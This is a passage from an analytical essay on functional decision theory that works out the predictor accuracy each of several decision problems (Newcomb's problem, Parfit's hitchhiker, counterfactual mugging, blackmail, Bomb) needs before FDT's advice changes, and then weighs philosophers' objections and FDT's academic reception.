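An FDT agent supplies the probabilities P and the graph G as inputs, based on her own evidence. If she has no reason to believe in a predictor, her graph won't contain one. Even if it does, she won't necessarily take only one box. If Newcomb's predictor tossed a coin, box B would be full half the time whatever her function returned, so she would take both boxes and average $501,000 instead of $500,000.

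So FDT does not presuppose that predictors exist. But this only partly answers the complaint that its advice is idle. If the condition for agreement held in every decision anybody faced, FDT would be a more laborious way of following CDT, because the agent would also have to fill in the logical dependence in G. Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done this for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and they call doing so perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. They therefore also need cases in which the condition fails, and their argument is stronger if those cases do not require extraordinary predictors.

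### Perfect prediction as a limiting case

Yudkowsky and Soares treat perfect prediction as "the limiting case", in which the agent is deterministic and the predictor's model of her is flawless. Soares defended this simplification in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent suspected that many problems with perfect predictors contradict themselves. In XOR blackmail, for example, an agent who has received the letter seems able to get rid of her termites by paying, because a perfect predictor would never send the letter to someone who has termites and pays.

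Soares replied that the problem works just as well if the predictor is right 99% of the time, and probably even at 51% if termites are expensive enough compared with the payment. He also argued that impossible suppositions arise in other decisions too. A deterministic agent who compares several options will take only one of them, so she has to reason about some that could never have happened.

A simple calculation supports his guess about 51%. Suppose the house is as likely as not to have termites. An EDT agent who gets the letter calculates a 49% chance of termites if she pays and a 51% chance if she refuses. Lowering the chance of a $1,000,000 loss by two percentage points is worth $20,000 to her, so she pays the $1,000. CDT and FDT agents refuse however accurate the predictor is, because paying doesn't remove termites. EDT and FDT therefore disagree even when the predictor is barely better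 than chance. Whether CDT and FDT also disagree with such a weak predictor depends on how much accuracy the other problems need.

### The accuracy Newcomb's problem requires

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the same for people who take one box and people who take two. Assume for now that all of this accuracy comes from tracking the agent's decision function, and none of it from mere correlations, such as a link between choices and age. The FDT agent's expected payoffs are then

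- for one box: R × $1,000,000
- for both boxes: (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

One box is better when (2R − 1) × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means when R is above 0.5005.

If a predictor reads the agent perfectly in a fraction d of cases and tosses a coin in the rest, it is right every time in the first group and half the time in the second. Its accuracy is then R = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2R − 1. The fraction d is the tracking share, the proportion of cases in which the forecast would have been different if the agent's function had returned something else. At an accuracy of 0.5005, d is one in a thousand, so an agent who gives up $1,000 for that extra chance of $1,000,000 breaks even on average.

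This threshold predates FDT and comes from David Lewis, who would have taken both boxes however good the predictor was. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) asked how reliable a prediction must be before causal and evidential reasoning conflict. He averaged the agent's confidence that the prediction is right if she takes one box and her confidence that it is right if she takes both. The conflict begins when this average exceeds (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. With the usual prizes, the threshold is 0.5005, which Lewis called "not a very high standard of reliability". He thought that a "very imperfect and very unreliable replica" of the agent might meet it.

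Averaging the two figures also deals with Levi's predictor, which always forecasts "both" and so averages 0.5 however good its overall record. A predictor that always forecasts "one box" is just as useless. When Martin Gardner described the problem in *Scientific American* in 1973, the letters he received favoured one box by 5 to 2, according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). This predictor would have been right about more than 70% of those correspondents, but it would fill box B for everyone, so an FDT agent who knew this would take both boxes.

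In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) reaches the same condition by considering a policymaker who could teach a whole population one decision theory and wants people to be as rich as possible. Δ is the increase in the probability of a "both" forecast if everyone follows CDT instead of EDT. CDT leaves people richer if Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, and EDT does if Δ is greater. Sjölander suggests that a person's decision theory might show in her eye movements, body language or neural activity, in which case Δ could be large. If nothing the predictor observes depends on the theory, Δ is zero and CDT does better.

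Sjölander doesn't discuss how FDT would fare, but his result covers any theory that makes everyone take one box, provided the predictor is equally good at recognising the theory's followers. The result helps support the low threshold because it is based on the money people would receive and doesn't assume that either theory's way of reasoning is correct. With the usual prizes, Δ only has to exceed 0.001.

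The threshold is so low that FDT can recommend one-boxing even to an agent who thinks the predictor is probably a fraud. Suppose she gives a 1% chance that it tracks her perfectly and a 99% chance that its forecasts have nothing to do with her. Her expected tracking share is 0.01, ten times what she needs, so by FDT she should take one box. Defenders of FDT therefore no longer have to prove that anyone predicts well. But they should be a little uneasy, because the recommendation depends almost entirely on the size of the prize, and a stranger can always promise a bigger one.

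A track record would help little so close to the threshold. Distinguishing an accuracy of 0.5005 from chance by two standard errors would take about 4 million forecasts, and an accuracy of 0.51 would take about 10,000. An agent who suspects that a predictor is only slightly better than chance has to rely on her understanding of how it works. For an FDT agent, this means judging a subjunctive dependence, and nobody yet has a general method for doing that.

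### The hitchhiker and the counterfactual mugging

The threshold in Parfit's hitchhiker is even lower. Let R be the probability that the driver judges correctly whether the agent will pay. An agent who would pay loses $1,000 when the driver believes her and $1,000,000 when the driver doesn't. An agent who would not pay loses $1,000,000 when the driver sees through her and nothing when the driver is fooled. Being the paying kind is better when

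R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000 < R × $1,000,000,

which holds when R is above about 0.50025. The threshold is closer to one half than in Newcomb's problem because the agent pays only when she gets the ride. With a driver this unreliable, that is about half the time, so the disposition to pay costs her about $500 on average instead of $1,000. The transparent-box problem has the same threshold if the agent would take both boxes on finding box B empty.

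Vladimir Nesov posed the problem of counterfactual mugging on LessWrong in 2009. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid the $100 on tails. The coin lands tails. The predictor explains these rules and asks for the $100, though the agent can no longer gain anything by paying.

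A CDT agent refuses, because handing over $100 cannot change how the coin landed. An EDT agent also refuses, because once she knows it was tails, the news that she pays is only the news that she is $100 poorer. An FDT agent who chooses among policies asks what her function should return on the input "tails". The predictor would have consulted that same output if the coin had landed heads. The two policies are worth

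- for paying: ½ × R × $10,000 − ½ × $100
- for refusing: ½ × (1 − R) × $10,000.

Paying is better when (2R − 1) × $10,000 is more than $100, so R, the predictor's accuracy, must be above 0.505. With a perfect predictor, paying would be worth $4,950 on average and refusing would be worth nothing.

When the coin lands heads, the predictor's forecast can't be checked, because the predictor rewards the agent for what she would have done on tails and she never faces that choice. Evidence about R has to come from other occasions, when the predictor made a forecast, the coin landed tails, and someone actually paid or refused.

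### Mechanical blackmail

In mechanical blackmail, the agent can pay a blackmailer $1,000 to prevent a loss of $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes wrongly expects people to pay and threatens them, only for them to refuse. She makes no other kind of mistake, so she still threatens everyone who would pay.

Let e be the probability that the blackmailer mistakenly threatens an agent who would refuse to pay. An agent disposed to pay always receives the threat and loses $1,000. An agent disposed to refuse receives it with probability e and then loses $1,000,000, so refusing has the lower expected loss when e is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, which gives an expected loss of $900. Their FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the threat, when she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her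 $1,000,000. She accepts this loss because being disposed to refuse saves her $100 on average.

They add that she would pay if the error rate were "0.011%". This is wrong by their own method, because an error rate of 0.011% gives an expected loss of only $110, which makes refusing even better. At 0.11% the expected loss is $1,100, and paying is better. The printed figure seems to have an extra zero. The paper contains at least one other similar slip, giving a value of $999,000 for taking one box where its own figures yield $990,000.

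Weak prediction is not enough in the blackmail problem. If the blackmailer is equally accurate about people who pay and people who refuse, refusing is better only when her accuracy is above 0.999. The threshold in Newcomb's problem is only 0.5005, because someone who takes one box gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000. Someone who refuses the blackmailer saves $1,000 but runs a small risk of losing $1,000,000, so the predictions must be far more accurate. Bomb, an imaginary case that critics use against FDT, also requires a nearly infallible predictor.

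A defender can reply that the blackmailer herself needs this accuracy. Publication would cost her $1,000,000 too, so she profits only if more than 1,000 victims pay for each one who refuses. If refusers are at all common, a blackmailer with ordinary judgment would do better not to start the program. This reply is fair for blackmailers who fear exposure, but one who didn't mind publication could send threats to everybody, and an FDT agent who knew that would pay.

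The agent would also struggle to know that the error rate was below 0.1%. In Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Omega has been right in all 100 observed cases, but a predictor with a 3% error rate would have about a one in twenty chance of matching that record. To be 95% sure that the blackmailer's error rate was below 0.1%, an agent would need to hear of about 3,000 people who would have refused, all of whom the blackmailer left alone.

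### Ordinary stakes

The thresholds just above one half depend on a large prize that is 100 or 1,000 times the small one. For Newcomb's problem with a large prize s times the size of the small one, the accuracy must exceed

1/2 + 1/(2s).

If the large prize is 10 times the small one, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, as Neal also notes. If it is twice the small one, the threshold is 0.75, and if the prizes are equal, no predictor is good enough. Lewis acknowledged in a footnote that when the small prize is worth enough compared with the large one, the two kinds of reasoning no longer conflict and everyone should take the sure thing.

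Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, ran the 10-to-1 version as a computer simulation, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. Their agent follows a different theory from FDT, but it too compares policies and takes into account that the forecast varies with the policy. It could also randomise, taking one box with any probability. The programmers set how accurately the predictor read the agent's policy, anywhere between 0.5 and 1. In runs of 1,000 episodes the agent took one box when the accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below. At exactly 0.55 every policy earns $5.50 on average. Since the programmers gave the agent the predictor's accuracy, the simulation confirms the arithmetic and shows that a program can act on it, but doesn't test whether real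 predictors are that accurate.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the other player takes the predictor's place. Lewis's version uses the usual stakes. Each prisoner can take $1,000, and receives $1,000,000 if the other leaves the $1,000 alone. Leaving the $1,000 is again the better choice if the probability m that the two players choose alike is above 0.5005. Textbooks often use payoffs that are closer together, such as 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector whose partner gets 0. Cooperating is then worth 3m and defecting is worth m + 5(1 − m), so cooperating is better only if m is above 5/7, or about 0.71. If the partner's choice mirrors the agent's in a share d of cases and is otherwise a coin toss, d has to exceed 3/7, compared with 1/1,000 in Lewis's version.

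| Problem | Stakes | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's hitchhiker | $1,000 against $1,000,000 | 0.50025 |
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000 against $1,000,000 | 0.5005 |
| Counterfactual mugging | $100 against $10,000 | 0.505 |
| Newcomb's problem, 10 to 1 | $1 against $10 | 0.55 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 | 0.71 |
| Mechanical blackmail | $1,000 against $1,000,000 | 0.999 |

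A defender who says any predictor better than chance will do is therefore right only about problems at the top of this table. Few everyday choices offer a benefit a thousand times larger than the sacrifice. A favour that takes an hour might bring a return worth five or ten hours. The other person's predictions then have to be right at least 60% of the time for the five-hour return, or 55% for the ten-hour return, and that accuracy has to come from how the agent decides. Whether people judge one another that well is an empirical question.

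### Nozick's doubt

Nozick thought the predictor had to be almost certain to be right, and presumed that at 60% accuracy everyone would take both boxes. With the usual prizes, an FDT agent would value one box at $600,000 and both at $401,000, so by its calculation those people would give up an expected $199,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes at every accuracy, and EDT and FDT agents switch to one box at 50.05%, so under none of the three theories does an agent switch between 60% and 99%.

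The diminishing value of money doesn't explain his presumption either. For someone with a total wealth of $10,000 who values each doubling equally, the threshold in Newcomb's problem rises only to about 0.505.

Neal gives a better reason for wanting high accuracy. If a predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent can suspect that some unusual trait puts her among the 10% it gets wrong, so its success with most people tells her little about her own case. This is much harder to believe if the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. An FDT agent would have the corresponding worry that the predictor's model fits other people's decision functions better than hers. That worry affects how confident she can be that R applies to her, but not how high R has to be.

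Low accuracy also weakens the argument that FDT agents end up rich. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, anyone could tell one-boxers from two-boxers by their winnings. At 51%, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers average $491,000, but 49% of one-boxers get nothing and 49% of two-boxers get $1,001,000. FDT agents are still better off on average, but an onlooker would have trouble telling which group was which.

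Neal points out that the argument from average winnings, which Arif Ahmed and Huw Price made for EDT using a predictor with 95% accuracy, applies equally at 51%. Anyone it convinces at 95% should therefore accept it at 51%. But someone who feels sure that taking one box at 51% is a mistake has reason to doubt the argument at 95% too. Neal believes that taking both boxes is clearly rational when a predictor is only moderately accurate, and he would take one box only if the predictor were so good that it must be simulating his thoughts.

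## The case that the theory fails even if predictors exist

Some philosophers would reject FDT even if excellent predictors were common. Schwarz set out much of the case in 2018. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) added a counterexample called Bomb, and in June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog combined and extended their arguments. All three accept, for the sake of argument, a predictor who almost never errs. They object that FDT is missing key parts, so it doesn't settle what to do when facing such a predictor, and that the advice its supporters draw from it is absurd.

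The two complaints work best as alternatives, because a theory that recommends nothing can't recommend absurd acts. Either FDT has no definite content, or it recommends absurd acts once someone completes it the way its supporters want.

### Supposing that a function returned something else

An FDT agent who is about to take one box has to ask what box B would contain if her function returned "both". Her function in fact returns "one box", so this question is a counterpossible. Schwarz gives three reasons to doubt that such questions have usable answers.

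Mathematicians often suppose something impossible in order to refute it. To show that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so an FDT agent who reasoned this way would conclude that if her function returned "both", box B would be empty, and also that it would hold $1,000,000. MacAskill runs into a similar problem when he tries to picture the closest world in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. The laws of nature depend on mathematics, so he ends up picturing a world without atoms or electrons. An agent who reasoned like this would think that every option except the one she takes leads to a universe with nothing of value in it.

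Schwarz also doubts that the agent's beliefs would still obey the rules of probability. When the agent supposes that her function returns something other than its actual output, she presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But those axioms entail that the function doesn't return the supposed output, and under the ordinary rules, anyone certain of the axioms must also be certain of what they entail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT can use a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz replies that the theorem assumes probabilities that obey the rules.

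Schwarz's remaining worry is how much else changes when an agent supposes that her decision rule returns a different output. Suppose the same rule leads her to take one box whether box A holds $1,000 or $1,001. When she supposes that it returns "both boxes" for $1,000, should she hold fixed that it returns "one box" for $1,001? If not, Schwarz warns, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

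Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians can reason comfortably about a claim such as "the twin prime conjecture is false" while unsure of it, even though either the claim or its negation is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions about how a forecast would change, and people already think about such questions when they notice somebody predicting them. Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, answered the worry about probability in comments on a draft of MacAskill's critique by pointing to logical induction. This method assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, and it doesn't require certainty about everything that known facts entail. But Demski conceded that researchers had so far used it only to define a conditional closer in spirit to EDT than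 to FDT.

That concession matters because there is an easy way to make the agent's question well defined. She doesn't yet know what her function will return, so she can ask how much money she would expect to get if she learned that it returns "one box", and ask the same about "both". Bentham's Bulldog argues that this turns FDT into a version of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take two boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that her function returns "one box" would make the agent more confident that she lacks the gene and that box B is full. She would therefore take one box, but FDT is supposed to recommend both, since her function has no influence on her genes.

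Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't solve this. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a program that checks people for the smoking lesion, then damages the health of those who have it and makes them likelier to smoke. If an agent's algorithm returns "refrain", that is evidence that the program didn't harm her, so she would refrain, which is the mistake FDT was designed to avoid. FDT needs a kind of dependence that covers more than causation but not every evidential correlation, and nobody has defined it.

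Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", which may be false but is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar variant, in which the agent imagines running some function other than her own. They reject it because the predictor modelled her actual function. She would therefore also have to imagine every predictor of that function forecasting as though the function behaved differently, which brings back the impossible supposition.

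This answer seems too hasty when applied to an ordinary predictor. If the agent were a different kind of person, a predictor who studied her would have made a different forecast, and supposing this involves no logical contradiction. The impossible supposition is harder to avoid when two systems compute the same function but have no shared history, like humans and aliens who each discover arithmetic. FDT's supporters could give up such cases and keep most of those about predictors. The resulting theory would be close to the philosopher Justin Fisher's disposition-based decision theory, which Schwarz thinks FDT already resembles.

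Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT has the same kind of problem. They say that a causal theorist who imagines taking one box while the forecast stays fixed is imagining that the agent's body acts differently while her decision function does not change. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

Schwarz denies that CDT has to consider impossible scenarios. When he considers what would happen if somebody took one box, he imagines that her decision function returns "one box" too, and nothing in that scenario is impossible. He says that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms don't appeal to impossible propositions to evaluate ordinary options. His rebuttal succeeds as long as an agent's decision function is a fact about her that could have been different. Somebody who treats the function as a fixed mathematical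 object has to call the scenario impossible, but a causal theorist has no reason to treat it that way.

Demski made a more general version of the charge, arguing that if physics is mathematics, then supposing that a physical event went differently means supposing that some mathematics is different, so CDT needs counterpossibles after all. Another commenter answered that anyone can change the state of a physical system in a mathematical model and calculate what happens next. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument. So the gap is a bigger problem for FDT than for CDT.

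Bentham's Bulldog goes further and says that FDT "falls silent" even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent. That is an exaggeration, because if a problem specifies how likely each forecast is under each policy, anybody can calculate what the policies earn without supposing anything impossible, as in the table for transparent boxes. Demski makes this point about updateless decision theory, which in single-player problems amounts to choosing the best strategy in a game tree. The missing theory matters when nobody has specified those figures, as would be the case with any real predictor, and the agent has to work out for herself whether a forecast depends on how she decides.

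### When two systems run the same algorithm

Yudkowsky and Soares explained subjunctive dependence with two calculators that compute the same sum. MacAskill also uses two calculators, to argue that no fact settles whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm. One is ordinary. The other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so for 2 + 2 it displays –4. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or it may be running the same algorithm as the ordinary one in a country where people write positive numbers with a minus sign. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs is a matter of interpretation. If so, FDT recommends one box under one interpretation of the predictor's simulation and two boxes under another.

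Several readers replied that the choice of interpretation doesn't matter. If u(x) is what the ordinary calculator displays after input x, and f(x) is what the foreign one displays, then f(x) = –u(x) for every x, so anyone who knows one display can work out the other. The two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that they match once their inputs and outputs are relabeled. In Newcomb's problem, a simulation that prints "deux boîtes" when the agent would take two boxes is as informative as one that prints "two boxes". The predictor has to read the output correctly to fill the box correctly, and this requirement determines which interpretation is relevant.

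This deals with the calculators, but relabelling needs limits, because with enough freedom to choose labels, one could match almost any process to almost any other. MacAskill imagines that part of the American economy is isomorphic to the agent's algorithm. To suppose that her algorithm returned a different output, the agent would also have to suppose a different economy, and that difference could outweigh the $1,000,000 in the box. Demski agreed that a satisfactory account must not have this consequence.

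A reader of Bentham's Bulldog pointed to an account of computation by the philosopher David Chalmers that excludes many accidental matches. For Chalmers, a physical system implements a computation only if its parts correspond to those of the computation and its causal workings follow the same rules, even for inputs and states that never occur. A stretch of economic history that happens to match a record of someone's thoughts fails this test, because nothing guarantees that the match would have continued if that person had faced a different problem.

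However, Chalmers's account may be too strict for FDT. It compares internal workings, and a predictor using notes on scratch paper doesn't work internally like the person she predicts. FDT needs a looser relation, in which two systems agree on the choice at hand for reasons connected with how the agent chooses. Practical tests can help detect this relation. A programmer can run two programs on many inputs and look for one on which they differ, and an experimenter can change what subjects decide while leaving their background alone, then see whether the forecasts change too. Engineers already use similar tests to tell whether one piece of software can replace another. An FDT agent could treat the results as evidence and assign a probability that the two systems match, as she does with other uncertain facts.

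These tests work for identical programs and faithful simulations, but it's unclear from them how to treat near-copies. Bentham's Bulldog asks whether a change in his algorithm would change his brother's, or whether a change in one version of an AI model would change the next version. Observed agreement isn't enough to answer this, because merely statistical agreement doesn't count under FDT. MacAskill adds that the theory's advice would have to change abruptly somewhere between a mere correlation and a full simulation.

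Bentham's Bulldog also describes what he calls a paradox. He imagines a prisoner's dilemma with someone who was psychologically identical to him until that moment, and who defects. He should then defect too. But if both defect, they seem to run the same algorithm, so he should have cooperated. If he cooperates, though, they don't run the same algorithm, so he should defect. He admits that the puzzle can't arise from what he knows, because if he knew the other's choice, they would no longer have the same information. He asks instead what he has most "objective reason" to do. FDT takes the agent's own probabilities as an input and was never meant to answer that question, so this puzzle is a weaker objection than the one about near-copies.

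### Bomb

MacAskill's other main argument would apply even to a finished version of FDT. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her to find out which box she would take. It put a bomb in the left box if it predicted that she would take the right one, and otherwise planted no bomb. It errs once in a trillion trillion cases. It also left a note saying that it had predicted she would take the right box and had therefore planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe, has a happy life, and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

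CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent goes left and burns, because she reasons that if her function returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, so there would almost certainly be no bomb and she would save $100.

MacAskill says that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. He regards the principle as one of the most basic requirements on a decision theory. Even if a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything, he says, a similar principle for near-certainty would serve the same purpose.

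Whether an FDT agent goes left depends on how often the predictor errs and how bad the fire is. Let e be the error rate, the same for both predictions, and let L be her loss from burning to death. An agent disposed to go left meets a bomb only when the predictor errs, so she expects to lose e × L. An agent disposed to go right when she sees a bomb pays $100 unless the predictor errs, in which case she finds the left box empty and takes it for nothing. Going left is better when

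e × L < (1 – e) × $100,

which for a large L means when e is below about $100 / L. If she values her death at a loss of $10 million, she goes left only when the error rate is below 1 in 100,000. At MacAskill's error rate she would go left unless she valued her death at more than $10²⁶.

If the bomb counts as a $10 million loss and the predictor is right 99% of the time, as in Newcomb's problem, a disposition to go left costs an expected $100,000 and a disposition to go right costs $99, so the FDT agent goes right. She also goes right if she slightly doubts the predictor. Even if she otherwise trusts it completely, a 1 in 50,000 chance that it tosses a coin is enough to make her pay the $100. One commenter on MacAskill's critique made the same point informally, saying that an agent who sees the bomb has more likely been misinformed about the predictor. No real person could rule out such doubts,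 so FDT would hardly ever recommend that a real person choose the bomb.

But this reply works only against the most shocking version of the case. Another commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine, to remove the distraction of a tiny chance of a horrible death. FDT then recommends going left whenever the error rate is below 1 in 11. With a predictor who is right 95% of the time, going left costs $50 on average and going right costs $95. An agent who sees the fine in the box and takes it anyway still violates Guaranteed Payoffs, and the predictor needs no extraordinary powers.

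A case from Bentham's Bulldog is harder to dismiss, because the loss remains terrible even with a mediocre predictor. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent and wakes her only if it forecasts that, thirty years after waking, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. Its forecasts are 99.9% accurate. Let V be the value of waking up, c the cost of losing the leg and R the accuracy. Being disposed to cut is worth R × (V – c), and being disposed not to is worth (1 – R) × V. Cutting is the better policy when

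c < V × (2R – 1) / R.

If the predictor is 99.9% accurate, an FDT agent cuts off her leg if losing it is less than 99.9% as bad as never waking. At 60% accuracy, she still does it if losing the leg is less than a third as bad. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000. Anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because of the earlier forecast, but that the woman should keep her leg, has to explain the difference.

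### Replies to Bomb

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw, and one commenter argued that this detail changes the verdict. If the simulation saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box, as any sensible person would. An agent who finds a bomb there can conclude that the predictor erred. Her response to seeing a bomb did not influence the forecast, so updateless decision theory also tells her to pay the $100. The verdict that she should take the box with the bomb requires a simulation that also saw a bomb and a note.

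Some defenders say that in that version she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, going left harms nobody and spares the real person a bomb. Bentham's Bulldog replies that he can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case a conscious agent knows she is real. He adds that a selfish simulation would have no reason to care what happens to the person outside. The commenter conceded something close to this second point, saying that updateless decision theory in effect makes an agent care about her copies and that people may not care about theirs in that way. The predictor might also predict her choice without simulating her, so this defence covers only some versions of Bomb.

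Demski's main reply is that we should judge a policy by its expected value before the agent sees anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. By that measure, going left wins in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. He compares the critics to a gambler who loses a bet at hugely favourable odds and then complains that betting was irrational. A commenter who works at MIRI compares the critics to people who call the passengers of a crashed plane stupid for boarding it.

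Neither comparison quite fits. The gambler has already lost his stake and the passengers can't get off, but the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 and live. The MIRI employee gave a better example. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, and the agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. The predictor pays a winner only if it forecasts that she would have paid after losing. She calls heads, the coin lands tails, and she can walk away without penalty. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should walk away. But someone who would walk away never collects when she wins, so the bet is worth nothing to her, while someone who would pay gains 50 cents on average. The loser can still escape, as in Bomb, yet many people will feel that she should pay.

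MacAskill objected to judging choices by prior expectations. Suppose someone thought she preferred avocado to hummus, then tasted both and found she prefers hummus. If her choice is judged by her earlier beliefs, he says, she should order avocado. Demski answered that a policy can respond to what the agent learns. Even by her earlier beliefs, the best policy is to order whichever she turns out to prefer, so she orders hummus. Usually, following the best policy and responding to evidence in the ordinary way lead to the same act. They can lead to different acts when something else depends on how she would respond to the evidence, as the planting of the bomb does.

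So Demski's standard is coherent and doesn't require anyone to ignore evidence, but the critics reject it. MacAskill would describe the choice as one between a fiery death and a $100 fee, and for CDT and EDT that description leaves out nothing important. Demski thinks it leaves out how the agent came to face the choice, and that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify a procedure that puts agents into it. Several commenters noticed that the hitchhiker who pays in the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. To people who think she should pay, MacAskill is assuming what he needs to prove when he relies on that principle.

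In July 2026 a defender of a modified FDT compared Bomb to ransomware. A criminal can lock a company's files and demand $100, but he loses money if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. He rarely attacks a company known to refuse. If he misjudges such a company once and attacks, its refusal is very costly, but that cost is part of a policy that has kept it safe. The structure and arithmetic are the same as in mechanical blackmail.

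The comparison makes such a policy easier to understand, but part of its appeal comes from a feature that MacAskill removed. A real company that refuses today discourages future criminals, a causal benefit that a CDT agent would also count. The last person in the universe has nobody to discourage. Schwarz removes the same benefit from his own example, in which a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face a similar situation again. He calls refusing insane, but admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its judgement "from neutral premises".

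The same deadlock affects the claim that FDT agents end up better off. Schwarz would compare agents who face the same problem, however they came to face it. CDT agents do better among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, or who see a full box B. Demski would compare agents before the forecast is made, and FDT agents do better on that comparison. Schwarz accepts this for selfish agents, but doesn't think the comparison is the right test of a decision theory.

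Schwarz also describes a case, called Procreation, where he thinks FDT agents don't do better in any meaningful sense. A man is deciding whether to have children, which would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. A CDT agent with the same father would have none and be happier. One reader objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way, but Schwarz replied that the influence only has to be probable. A better defence is that the childless man owes his existence to a father who followed FDT. If his father had also followed CDT, he would have had no children.

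### How academic philosophers have received FDT

Schwarz recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit their paper after major revisions, but it had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short in its clarity, use of earlier work and arguments, and that a few more rounds of revision could probably have made it publishable. He says the editors rejected it mainly for its presentation, not because Yudkowsky and Soares were outsiders.

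MacAskill wrote his critique because many people in the rationalist community around LessWrong took FDT seriously, while academic decision theorists did not and had said little publicly about why. He described the critique as sloppier than a philosophy paper. He concluded that the problems were fatal to FDT in its current form. He thought a great deal of work might repair the gaps about counterpossibles and algorithms, but saw little reason to attempt it, since any version of FDT would still violate Guaranteed Payoffs.

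Bentham's Bulldog at first counted one academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, Ben Levinstein, Soares's co-author on *Cheating Death in Damascus*. A later correction says that Levinstein does not accept it and lowers the count to zero. But his University of Illinois staff profile, *Ben Levinstein*, calls him a proponent of FDT "on some days". The profile mentions funding from an FTX grant programme, so it probably dates from around 2022, and he may have changed his mind since. It suggests he once had some sympathy for the theory, but not that he was ever firmly committed to it.

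Whether FDT has no academic converts also depends on who counts as one. The defender who made the ransomware comparison has published on decision theory, and academics such as Gauthier, Fisher and Meacham have proposed related views. Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should distrust a theory that nearly all relevant experts reject after considering it at length. But the two critiques he recommends are a blog post and a forum note. The lack of academic converts is some evidence against FDT, but it would be stronger evidence if more decision theorists had published detailed assessments of the theory.

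## Whether it matters how a prediction is made

The low accuracy thresholds for Newcomb's problem depend on the assumption that the predictor gets all of its accuracy from tracking the agent's decision function. Without that assumption, accuracy is a poor guide to what FDT recommends. An FDT agent may have a good reason to take one box when the predictor is right 55% of the time, yet no reason to do so with a different predictor that is right 90% of the time.

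### Accuracy that comes from elsewhere

An EDT agent responds to any correlation between her act and the money in box B. An FDT agent responds only if the forecast depends on her decision function, and the tracking share d measures how often it does. Suppose that in a share d of cases the forecast follows whatever her function returns, and that in the remaining cases other facts settle it. Let g be the chance that box B is full in those remaining cases. Her expected payoffs are

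- for one box: d × $1,000,000 + (1 − d) × g × $1,000,000
- for both boxes: (1 − d) × g × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The term with g is the same in both lines, so it does not affect the choice. Taking one box is better when d × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, that is, when d is above 0.001. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this condition.

Suppose half of all people carry a gene that inclines them towards taking one box. Nine in ten carriers take one box, and nine in ten non-carriers take both. A predictor that looks only at the gene, and fills box B for carriers, correctly predicts 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers. An EDT agent who doesn't know whether she carries the gene values one box at $900,000 and both at $101,000, so she takes one. But her genes would have been the same if her decision function had returned something else, so d is zero. An FDT agent therefore gives box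 B an even chance of being full whichever she chooses. She values one box at $500,000 and both at $501,000, so she takes both.

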